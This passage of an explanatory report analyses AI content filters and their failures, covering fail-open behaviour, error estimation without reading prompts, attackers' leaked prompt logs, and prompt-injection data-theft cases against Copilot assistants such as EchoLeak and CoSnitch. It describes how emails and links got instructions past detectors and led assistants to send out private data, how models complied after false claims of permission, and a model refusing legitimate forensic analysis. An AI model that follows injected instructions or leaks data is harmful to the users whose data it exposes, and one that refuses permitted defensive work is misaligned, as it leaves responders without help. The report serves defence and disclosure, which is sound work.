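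| The agent's guardrail has no controls for tools | Tool calls and tool responses go unscanned |
| The agent's guardrail includes Spotlighting | The control has no effect on the agent |
| A single request names a different guardrail | That guardrail replaces the usual one for the request |

The Spotlighting gap is easy to overlook because the guardrail includes the control even though it does nothing for the agent. The last row means that an administrator who checks a model's assigned guardrail can't be sure that every request went through it. The first cause that Microsoft's troubleshooting advice gives for harmful content passing through tool calls is that the customer never configured the tool-call checkpoints.

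Using an older API version can also leave a gap in protection. Microsoft advises customers to run live applications on the stable February 2024 version of its API, but to use a version from April 2024 or later if they want to detect indirect attacks. A developer who follows only the first recommendation may not get the document check. Microsoft's page on default policies uses an October 2024 version without a preview label, which is presumably both stable and recent enough to detect indirect attacks.

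### When blocking gets in the way

Customers sometimes weaken a filter because it interferes with legitimate work. In February 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that the violence filter was blocking an agent that worked with factual accident records (JDA, 2026). The customer had rewritten the agent's instructions in clinical language, but this helped only partly because the search results still triggered the filter. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that other customers had the same problem.

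When its prompt-attack detectors flag harmless text, Microsoft suggests annotating flagged text instead of blocking it, or exempting trusted sources from the document check. Annotating also lets any real attack through. Exempting a source is safe only if everyone who can write to it is trustworthy. For example, a company may trust its own mail server, but strangers write many of the emails on it.

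Neither suggestion would have helped JDA, because using annotate-only mode for violence requires approval and the mode isn't available for agents. JDA was therefore asking how to apply for an exemption.

Overblocking can hinder defenders in an emergency. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a breach in July 2026. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response. Talos attributes the refusal to the model's built-in guardrails, so it may have come from alignment training rather than a separate filter.

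### When the filter is unavailable

When a filter that runs as a separate service breaks down or responds too slowly, the system around it must either fail open, letting the request continue unchecked, or fail closed, stopping the request.

Azure OpenAI's content filter fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026. The application receives the model's text with the same status code as a normal answer. The only sign of the failure is an error object where the filter's results would normally be, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft recommends that developers check for this error.

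A developer who wants to fail closed therefore has to write that check and withhold the answer when the error appears. The check also has to use the right field name, which Microsoft's page gives as "content_filter_result" in its November 2025 version and "content_filter_results" in its April 2026 version. One of these may be a misprint, but software that looks for the wrong name will find no error and treat the unfiltered answer as checked.

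Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by the organisation behind Firefox, made the opposite choice in a connector that lets applications call Microsoft's prompt-attack detector. According to its documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields*, the connector treats any reply from Azure that it can't read as a detected attack. It gives the request the highest risk score, 1.0, and adds a note that it couldn't read the reply. An operator who counts detections without checking these notes could mistake technical faults for attacks.

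Failing closed does not protect against content that the filter never receives. Mozilla.ai's connector accepts a user's prompt, a list of documents or both, and sends Azure only what the developer supplies. If an application submits the prompt without the documents, the connector can mark the input as valid even though Azure has not checked the documents.

Whether a service should fail open or closed depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose it receives a million requests a day, one in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of requests. Failing open lets about 1,000 requests through unchecked, including one attack on average. Failing closed blocks that attack but also refuses about 999 harmless requests. A working filter with 90% recall would miss about 100 attacks that day, so a short random outage adds few more.

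The calculation changes if attackers notice the outage and send more requests while it lasts. It also depends on what the application can do. One unchecked request to an agent that transfers money could do more harm than a day of refused requests to a recipe assistant. A developer can also choose something in between, such as letting the agent answer questions during an outage but not use its tools.

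### Why operators can't count the misses

An operator can easily count the requests a filter blocks and have someone review them for false positives. Harmful requests that the filter misses are harder to find because the log marks them as allowed, the same as harmless requests.

Reviewers have to read many allowed requests to find the attacks a filter missed. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches 90% of them. Only about one in 10,000 allowed requests is a missed attack. To estimate the rate of misses to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find roughly 100 of them, which means reading about a million requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Reviewers can save time by reading only requests that look suspicious for some other reason, but they will then overlook attacks that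 look ordinary.

Often nobody is allowed to read the requests, a setting that Faulkner and colleagues call "human eyes-off". The privacy restrictions they describe include contracts and promises about data handling. Large AI platforms offer arrangements under which they keep no data or give their staff no access to it. In a stricter "machine eyes-off" setting, other models also can't read the text or receive a numerical representation from which someone could reconstruct it.

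These restrictions protect customers, who may put medical records or trade secrets into a prompt. But they may also prevent a provider from learning how often its filter is right, even if it knows how often the filter blocks something.

### Estimating errors without reading the prompts

Faulkner and colleagues published CorrectGuard, their method of predicting whether a filter's decision was correct, in October 2026. They start with public texts that already carry a label of harmful or harmless. They run a guardrail on these texts and record whether each decision matches the label. A second model, the correctness model, learns from these examples to estimate

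P(decision is correct, given the text and the decision)

It can then score decisions on live traffic that no person has labelled or read.

Live traffic will differ from the public texts, so the researchers tested the method on unfamiliar material. They trained the correctness model on 12 of their 13 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on all 13.

The three guardrails were IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The researchers used these downloadable models in place of commercial filters, which they did not test. The models' average accuracy across the 13 datasets ranged from 58% to 69%. The average gives a dataset of 400 texts the same weight as one of 6,000, which is another reason not to read it as an error rate for live traffic.

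The first row of the table shows the accuracy of assuming that every guardrail decision was correct. The other rows show how accurately each kind of correctness model judged those decisions.

| Method | Granite Guardian | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every decision is correct | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Phi-4, a smaller model trained for the task | 73% | 76% | 76% |
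| Small network using numerical representations | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Small network using privacy-protecting fingerprints | 59% | 67% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 did best by a wide margin, but it needs access to the text. The fingerprints in the last row are for the machine eyes-off setting. To make each one, the researchers removed personal information from the text, converted it into 3,072 numbers, kept only the sign of each number, and added random noise. For two of the three guardrails, using the fingerprints worked about as well as assuming that every decision was correct.

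The improvement with GPT-5.4 is not very surprising, because with only two possible labels, predicting whether a decision is correct is the same task as classifying the text again. If the guardrail calls a message harmless and the second model judges that wrong, it is in effect calling the message harmful. A provider that can let GPT-5.4 read every message could also use it as the filter, if it accepted the cost and delay. CorrectGuard makes more sense as an occasional check on the guardrail's decisions.

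Faulkner and colleagues recommend a similar use, in which the operator accepts the decisions with the highest correctness scores and passes the rest to a stronger filter if privacy rules allow it. If the operator tolerates errors in up to 10% of the accepted decisions, it could accept about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions with the best correctness model, but fewer than 2% with the fingerprint method.

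The scores can't replace a measured error rate. Even for the best combination of guardrail and correctness model, the predicted probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. To verify that a chosen cut-off keeps errors below 10%, an operator would also need labelled traffic, which the privacy rules don't allow.

### Attackers' prompt logs

Providers rarely publish what their filters miss, so some of the best evidence about real attackers comes from the attackers' own mistakes. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save users' prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of a large collection of these records from people who had used the tools to commit fraud, carry out break-ins and search for software flaws. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs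 reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target, and the model complied without proof. It found no sophisticated disguises or encodings. In one case, a model flagged a mass mailing as close to phishing, but stopped objecting when the operator claimed, falsely in Talos's view, that the recipients were former members of the operator's own site.

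Other refusals came too late. Someone with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model refused repeatedly as evidence of misuse accumulated, but by then it had supplied the basic tool. The user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. In another case, the model kept refusing, so the attacker continued with an uncensored model that the hosted filter could not affect.

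The models did not always comply. Talos describes several conversations in which a model asked for written authorisation before it would test a company's systems. Inexperienced attackers got much less out of the tools than skilled ones, whether or not the model cooperated. But even a moderately skilled attacker could do damage. One French-speaking operator used AI-assisted software with a list of 9,180 internet addresses and collected data from 54 targets, including passwords and source code. Talos recovered no conversation in that case, so it is unknown whether a model objected.

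Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection", but it uses "guardrails" more broadly than a customer comparing hosted filters would. The logged conversations mostly show a model's own refusals and rarely show whether a separate filter also examined the prompt. For the bookshop example, they are better evidence of the chance that the model complies than of the chance of a bypass.

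A better text classifier would not necessarily solve this problem, because an attacker who lies about owning a server can type the same sentence as a security professional who is telling the truth. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who test security for a living. A provider could instead verify identity or ownership outside the conversation, but this would be more trouble for honest users.

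The collection leaves out attackers who protect or delete their records, and it underrepresents those whose use of AI leaves no file on a computer Talos could find. Careful attackers may well use more elaborate methods, so the lack of sophistication in the logs is weak evidence about attackers in general. Talos also does not report how many attempts failed, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The logs do show that simple claims were enough for a number of real attackers, a weakness that a benchmark of ingenious jailbreaks would not measure.

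Some of the attackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts instead of paying for their own access. This seriously complicates a provider's efforts to monitor each account for repeated attempts, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of organised misuse of Azure OpenAI also relied on stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and alleges that its members used exposed customer credentials to enter accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI. They then allegedly sold access to others, who produced sexually explicit material, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

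In January 2025, Masada reported in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The court also allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing criminal referrals. It kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

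In this case the harm was complete as soon as the service produced an image and a user kept it, because there was no later safeguard like the bookshop's checkout. Microsoft says the users had to make deliberate efforts to get around its protections, but it has not published how many images they made, how many people the images depict, or how many requests the filters stopped. According to an email to its lawyers, one part of the operation had more than 3,500 users. That figure is unreliable because Microsoft believes some of the emails its lawyers received came from members trying to blame one another.

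The case also weakens the argument that account closures make attacks expensive. In the earlier calculation, an attacker needed about 50 accounts for one success. That is a real obstacle for someone who has to open and pay for each account, but much less of one for a group with a supply of stolen credentials. Closing a stolen account also cuts off its owner, so the provider has a reason to hesitate. Better protection of those credentials would have made the abuse harder without any change to the filters.

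### The closure of Google's Perspective API

A customer can also lose a filter if the supplier withdraws it. Publishers and online platforms moderate discussions with Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity and was one of the services Hartmann and colleagues audited. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will shut it down at the end of 2026.

Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective would remain active until 31 December 2026. It would accept requests for access or a larger quota only until February 2026, so a growing website could reach its limit months before the closure. Jigsaw offered no direct help with migration, noting only that various other tools had drawn on Perspective's abilities. It attributed the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

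Replacing the service also means choosing a new threshold and checking what the new filter misses. Suppose a newspaper holds back every comment that Perspective scores at 0.8 or higher, and these make up 3% of all comments. A score of 0.8 from another service may mean something different, so the same threshold could hold back 1% or 10%. The newspaper could run both services on the same comments for a few weeks and choose the new threshold that also holds back 3%. But the two filters would still stop different comments, so someone would have to read a sample of those that only one filter stopped to find out whether the new filter misses abuse that the old one caught.

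This comparison is possible only while Perspective still responds. For a website that has not switched to another service, the closure will have the same effect as a permanent outage. Its software will publish every comment unchecked if it fails open, or hold back every comment if it fails closed.

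## Case reports of assistants exposed to data theft after a filter failed

When a filter fails to protect an assistant that reads an employee's email and files, the assistant may carry out an attacker's instructions with that employee's access. This can do much more harm than a comment filter's failure, which lets a website publish an abusive comment. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published several demonstrations of such attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

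### From a bypass to a breach

The furniture company's assistant, which summarises suppliers' emails, leaks private data only if several things happen together. Text from an outsider has to reach the assistant. The filter has to pass it, and the model has to follow the instructions in it. The assistant needs access to something private, and the data needs a route out to the attacker. The bookshop's formula then becomes

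P(breach) = P(text arrives) × P(bypass) × P(compliance) × P(private data in reach) × P(route out)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a stranger sends the same malicious email to a company's 1,000 employees. The filter misses one copy and, because the text is identical, probably misses the rest. Over the next week, 200 employees ask a question that makes the assistant retrieve the email, and the model follows its instructions in half of those cases. If 60 of those 100 employees can open confidential files and nothing stops the data from leaving, the company has 60 leaks, compared with 6 if only 6 of them can open such files. If the data can't leave, there are no leaks, even though the filter missed the same emails.

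| What the company removes | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Attack from inside, for example through a stolen employee account |
| The filter's miss | Try another wording |
| Access to private data | Mislead the user with a false answer |
| The route out | Mislead the user, or alter data that the assistant can change |

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, gives a shorter list of conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His list omits the filter, which is worth treating separately. A developer can remove any of the three conditions by changing the application, but whether a filter misses an attack depends partly on how the attacker words it.

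A chatbot that answers questions from a public website has no private data, such as other people's emails, for an attacker to steal. A bypass may lead it to produce offensive text, but only the person who asked for the text sees it, unless they publish it. The text can embarrass the company, and it can hurt someone if it encourages self-harm or explains how to commit a crime.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. It searches a user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for material relevant to a question, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Anyone who can email an employee can therefore place text where Copilot may read it.

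In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported a way to exploit this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with a single email. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack started only when the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. In Aim Labs' demonstration, questions on various topics led Copilot to retrieve it.

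The attack could expose anything in the prompt or conversation, including earlier chat messages, the names of the user and the organisation, and any emails and files Copilot had fetched. This is less than the employee could open, but an attacker could tell Copilot to pick out the most sensitive part of it.

Microsoft's prompt-attack detector was the first control to fail. Ravia calls it a classifier for cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. It does the same job as the document detector in Prompt Shields, though Ravia does not say whether it is the same product. Emails carrying these injections are hard to recognise by their wording, and Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

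The detector's failure alone would not have leaked anything, because Copilot also removes outside links from its answers and Microsoft restricts the addresses that the Copilot page may contact. Both controls had gaps, but these were ordinary software flaws that Microsoft could find and close. The detector is harder to repair because the next attacker will use different words.

Ravia emphasizes a different step most, which he calls a scope violation. An email from outside the company caused the model to use information from inside it without the user's consent. A human assistant who received a stranger's letter asking for the firm's secrets would notice the mismatch without judging whether the letter sounded malicious. Ravia argues that guardrails should detect this mismatch. Aim Security had developed a guardrail that does, so it stood to gain if customers accepted his argument.

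Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to a post on Norton's community forum, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Security waited for the fix before publishing the details on 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

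Ravia says that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrator could have prevented the attack. An administrator could still have reduced the loss by restricting users' file permissions, because Copilot can't leak a file the user can't open.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The data security company Varonis found two later flaws in different products that share the Copilot name. SearchLeak, published in June 2026, affected the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click one link (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites would probably have let it through. Copilot then searched the victim's data without the victim typing a question.

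The search could cover any emails, calendar entries and indexed company files that the victim had permission to see. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* singles out login codes and password-reset links as the most urgent risk, because they may still be valid when the attacker receives them. Taler's worked example extracts only the subject line of one email, but a subject line can contain a login code, which could be enough to take over an account. Taler also lists salary data and acquisition plans as information Copilot could reach, though his example does not extract any of it.

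The guardrail that failed in SearchLeak checked Copilot's output. It neutralized unsafe content in the finished answer, but the victim's browser had already begun processing the answer as it streamed in, which left enough time for data to leave. Moderation filters have the same delay with streamed answers. A more accurate classifier running at the same point would not have helped.

Taler does not mention a prompt-attack detector, so it is unclear whether one examined the text in the link. He describes two other flaws. Copilot treated text from the link as a request from the user, and a restriction on outgoing connections had a gap. According to Taler, the attack needed all three flaws, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them.

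Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official notice for SearchLeak, dates from 4 June. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by then. It listed no exploitation and told customers they did not need to act. Taler does not say when Varonis reported the flaw.

CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes it as a threat to enterprises, but Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-24301 lists the product as "Copilot Web", not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Company data was at risk mainly where employees had connected work accounts to the consumer assistant.

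The attack again started with one click on a link. It could expose the user's Copilot chats and saved memory. If the user had connected email, file storage or a calendar, it could expose those too, so the damage depended heavily on which services were connected. In a test, Varonis retrieved an email containing a readable password.

Varonis attributes the theft to two weaknesses in Copilot, and does not report that a prompt-attack detector or moderation filter examined the malicious request and wrongly passed it. First, Copilot normally waits for the user to send a prompt that a link has filled in, but the flaw skipped that step. Second, Copilot used the connected apps and contacted an outside address as if the user had asked it to. CoSnitch is therefore much weaker evidence about filters than EchoLeak, though it shows how little an attacker needs once an assistant treats an outsider's prompt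 as the user's own.

Varonis also found that a web page could place lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, but only if the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions would then affect later conversations, even after the user changed their password. The user could delete them in the memory settings, although Varonis writes that they persist "forever". However, few people would think to check those settings.

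This may explain why CoSnitch scored higher than SearchLeak on the industry's ten-point severity scale (8.8 versus 6.5). Microsoft rated the risk to confidentiality as high for both, but for CoSnitch it also gave high ratings to the risks of an attacker altering data or disrupting the service.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Neither has reported any exploitation. Microsoft credits three people in its advisory, including one of its own employees and one from Varonis, but does not specify there whether they found the flaw independently. If they did, an attacker might also have found it during the eight months before the fixes.

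### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team that had discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack again began with an email that the victim did not need to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Copilot retrieved the email when the user made an ordinary request, and could then leak confidential data from work emails, chats and files.

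*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three attacks on Copilot in which emails got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. Each attack used a different route to send data out, and in one of them Microsoft's documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

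The comparison with EchoLeak supports a narrower criticism than Cato's verdict, quoted by Faisal, that "too little progress has been made" since then. Microsoft had closed the routes out that EchoLeak used, but an email could still get instructions past the detector, and Copilot still combined outside email with private data. Anyone who found a new route out could therefore rebuild the attack. Three successes by a specialist team do not show whether finding a route had become harder. For that, Cato would need to publish how long its researchers searched, as the organisers of public challenges do.

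### Demonstrations reported as crimes

Some news headlines made it sound as if criminals had carried out these attacks. For example, *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was about Varonis's demonstration of SearchLeak. A longer version of the headline included the words "patch now", but Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install.

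Windows Central published Okemwa (2026), *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility*, with an alternative headline that began "Attackers tricked Copilot", although the article's description correctly attributes the discovery to researchers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* is worded more carefully, and describes the exploit, SearchLeak, as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation.

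*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 5 December, had the most misleading headline. The full version referred to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". A campaign is a series of real attacks by the same group, but ReLeak is Cato's name for three flaws that its own researchers found. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November.

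"Hacker" can mean a researcher as well as a criminal, so using the word is not in itself an error. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) used it in describing Reprompt, an earlier one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, but identified the hackers in the next sentence as Varonis researchers. A company that mistakes a demonstration for an attack campaign may spend days looking for an intruder when it would do better to review which files its assistant can open.

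### How quickly the providers responded

In August 2026, researchers published a way to hide instructions to Grok, xAI's chatbot, from scanning. They had reported the problem in June, but unlike in the Copilot cases, the method still worked when they published it.

| Case | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 4 months |
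| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | about 5 months |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | – | by 4 June 2026 | – |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | about 8 months |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | – | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | – |
| Grok | Grok | June 2026 | not by publication in August | – |

The comparison between Microsoft and xAI reflects when researchers chose to publish at least as much as which company was quicker. Microsoft looks faster because it fixed every listed flaw before the details became public. But researchers published the Grok case about two months after reporting it, and Microsoft had not fixed EchoLeak, Reprompt or CoSnitch two months after those reports either. The researchers who found the Microsoft flaws waited longer to publish.

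The three known times also do not show that Microsoft was getting slower. CoSnitch combined several weaknesses, and one may have taken much longer to fix than the others, but Microsoft has not published when it fixed each one. A provider can also reduce the danger before the final fix, for example by temporarily switching off a feature, and the dates in the table would not reflect that.

The fixes reached all customers at once because the cloud providers changed their own servers, whereas companies that run software on their own computers may take months to install an update. However, customers depend entirely on the provider until it fixes the flaw. Users of Copilot Personal could have disconnected their email at any time during the eight months before the CoSnitch fix, but they had no public warning.

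### How common such failures are

These cases show that a missed prompt injection can combine with other flaws to expose private data in a widely used product. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts, so readers can't estimate from these cases how often this happens. The EchoLeak researchers needed only one email that worked, so they could have reported the same result against a detector that stops 99.9% of malicious emails or one that stops half of them.

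The list of published cases is also incomplete. Microsoft published another notice about information disclosure in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-26129, on 7 May 2026, a month before the SearchLeak notice. Willison wrote in June 2025 that similar data theft attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Copilot may feature so often because its wide use and access to valuable data attract researchers. Microsoft also issues public notices for cloud flaws that customers do not have to fix, so a provider that repaired such flaws silently would appear safer.

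Counting the cases over time has similar problems. The Next Web described EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as "three disclosures in six months", but the first and last were published a year apart. Even an accurate count could rise because more researchers were looking, even if the products were improving.

It is also hard to know whether anyone exploited the flaws. Microsoft can search its own records for signs of an attack, so its statements carry some weight. But Varonis says the outgoing traffic in CoSnitch looked the same as Copilot's normal activity, and that a change to Copilot's memory left no trace that security tools would flag. If that is right, Varonis's failure to see any exploitation is weak evidence that none occurred. The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to choose dramatic examples and to stress how hard an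 attack would be to notice.

### Limiting what a bypass can do

Least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires, can limit the damage when a filter misses an attack. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* recommends cancelling old sharing links, shrinking groups with overly broad access, and restricting sensitive files. Varonis sells software that does this automatically, but the advice follows from how Copilot works. Copilot can open whatever its user can open, including a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company years ago and forgot about.

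Consumers can do the equivalent by disconnecting apps they don't use. After CoSnitch, United Nations University advised users to do this and to check Copilot Personal's memory settings once a month. However, an assistant without access to a calendar can't arrange a meeting. In a company with tighter permissions, employees sometimes have to ask for a file and wait, and somebody has to review those requests.

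Least privilege can't protect data that the user needs. The login codes in SearchLeak were in the victim's own mailbox, and no permissions review would remove a user's access to that. A stricter design, following Ravia's idea of scope, would deny the assistant access to internal files while it is reading an email from outside the company. That would have prevented much of the exposure in EchoLeak. It would also prevent the kind of task that makes an office assistant worth buying, such as comparing a supplier's new quote with last year's contract for the furniture company.

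An application can stop data from leaving without restricting what the assistant can access. It can refuse to contact any address outside an approved list, and can remove links and other outside content from answers. These rules are attractive because they don't depend on recognising malicious wording. Users lose some functions, since an assistant that can't contact the web can't look up a supplier's current prices. GitHub accepted a smaller loss of function when it responded to a data theft flaw in its Copilot Chat by switching off images there completely.

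Such blocks have to cover every route, which is hard. In the Copilot cases, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all got through gaps in existing restrictions. Taler recommends reviewing every service on an approved list, because a trusted service may be able to pass data on to an untrusted one. He also recommends making the output safe before the browser displays it. Holding back the whole answer until the check finishes would lose the benefit of streaming, because users would wait longer to see any text. Checking each piece as it arrives would preserve most of the speed but would need more computation.

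Human confirmation is useful for actions that can be either legitimate or harmful, such as emailing a file to someone outside the company. The assistant prepares the action but doesn't carry it out until the user approves it. The approval request has to show what data will leave and who will receive it, because a general request to let Copilot continue would not help the user notice an attack.

The cost depends on how many actions need approval. Suppose each of the furniture company's 1,000 employees has an assistant that takes 40 actions a day, and each confirmation takes five seconds. Confirming everything would cost the company about 56 hours of work a day:

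1,000 × 40 × 5 seconds ≈ 56 hours

If only two of the 40 actions send data outside the company or make a change that is hard to undo, confirming those two would take less than three hours. It would probably also be safer, because people who approve 40 harmless requests a day soon stop reading them.

Asking the user for confirmation works only if the software requires approval for every way of sending data. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, data could leave while Copilot appeared to be answering a question, so a confirmation step for outgoing email would never have appeared. CoSnitch bypassed the step where the user normally decides whether to send the prompt. The check therefore has to be in software that neither the model nor a link can switch off.

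## How providers classify and answer reports of a bypass

Microsoft published security notices for several of the Copilot flaws because an attacker could have used them to read other people's data. When a researcher gets forbidden text past a filter without reaching anyone's data, the large providers mostly treat the finding as a content problem and handle it outside their ordinary security programmes.

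When a provider classifies a report as a security vulnerability, it usually rates the severity and may pay the researcher a reward, called a bug bounty. Both sides follow coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the weakness privately and publishes after the provider has had time to respond. Many policies also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Someone who reports a bad answer through a feedback button may get none of this.

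### What 264 AI vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the market research company Gartner. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%). Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, which is 18% of the sample and 29% of the 168 vendors that had a policy or at least a contact address.

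The percentages for particular kinds of issue have much smaller denominators, because they count only the policies that mention the issue:

| Issue | Mentions | In scope | Share of mentions in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |

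The 27% for jailbreaking is therefore three of 11 vendors, or about 1% of all 264. If one more had accepted jailbreaks, the figure would have been 36%. The 45% may overstate how many vendors want reports of offensive text, since the category also includes insecure output.

None of the study's named categories is specifically for bypassing a separate filter. Mindgard's altered text fits the category of adversarial example well, since that means an input someone has altered to make a model misjudge it. A vendor might accept the finding under that label but reject it as a jailbreak. The vendors that excluded AI issues mostly said that the reports showed no measurable security impact (eight vendors) or described expected behaviour (seven). Five said they couldn't reproduce such issues consistently.

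A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules but fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the terms of private bounties. Their sample favours well-known companies, and they suspect that smaller firms using other companies' models have done even less about AI. They collected policies up to August 2025, before Google and OpenAI rewrote their rules.

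Vendors' policies also don't match the public record of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving these vendors, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing answers relative to unpublicized data thefts. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track harmful content, but don't conclude that vendors should pay for reports of it.

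### Where a bypass falls in Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating drops one level to "important". An attack like EchoLeak would be critical by this standard.

Microsoft separately assesses content-related issues, including AI-generated hate speech, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. It decides only whether an issue is in scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. It considers how detailed the AI's answer is and whether the same information is available elsewhere. It concentrates on finished services rather than experimental ones.

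A filter bypass can lead to either kind of issue, or to neither:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Instructions in an email pass Prompt Shields, and an assistant sends out another user's file without a click | Critical prompt injection |
| A jailbreak makes a Microsoft chatbot write hateful text in the researcher's own session | Content-related issue, in or out of scope |
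| A jailbreak passes Prompt Shields, but the model refuses | Probably not a vulnerability, because no security impact follows |
| An altered hateful comment passes the moderation filter on a customer's website | Unclear |

The website case is unclear because all of Microsoft's content categories concern AI-generated content, and a person wrote the comment. The closest security category is input perturbation, altering a valid input so that a model gives the wrong output. Microsoft's example is an image classifier, so a text classifier should qualify too. But the critical and important ratings also require stolen data or privileged actions. Microsoft lists a lesser impact, in which the attacker only influences the output, but doesn't give it a severity rating. It reserves the right to classify anything its categories don't cover.

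A researcher who reported Mindgard's findings today couldn't predict their rating from Microsoft's published rules. Microsoft rated the findings moderate in 2024, but its current classification lists no moderate level for either prompt injection or input perturbation. Yet its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, offers $250 to $1,000 for moderate flaws in "inference manipulation", the group that contains both.

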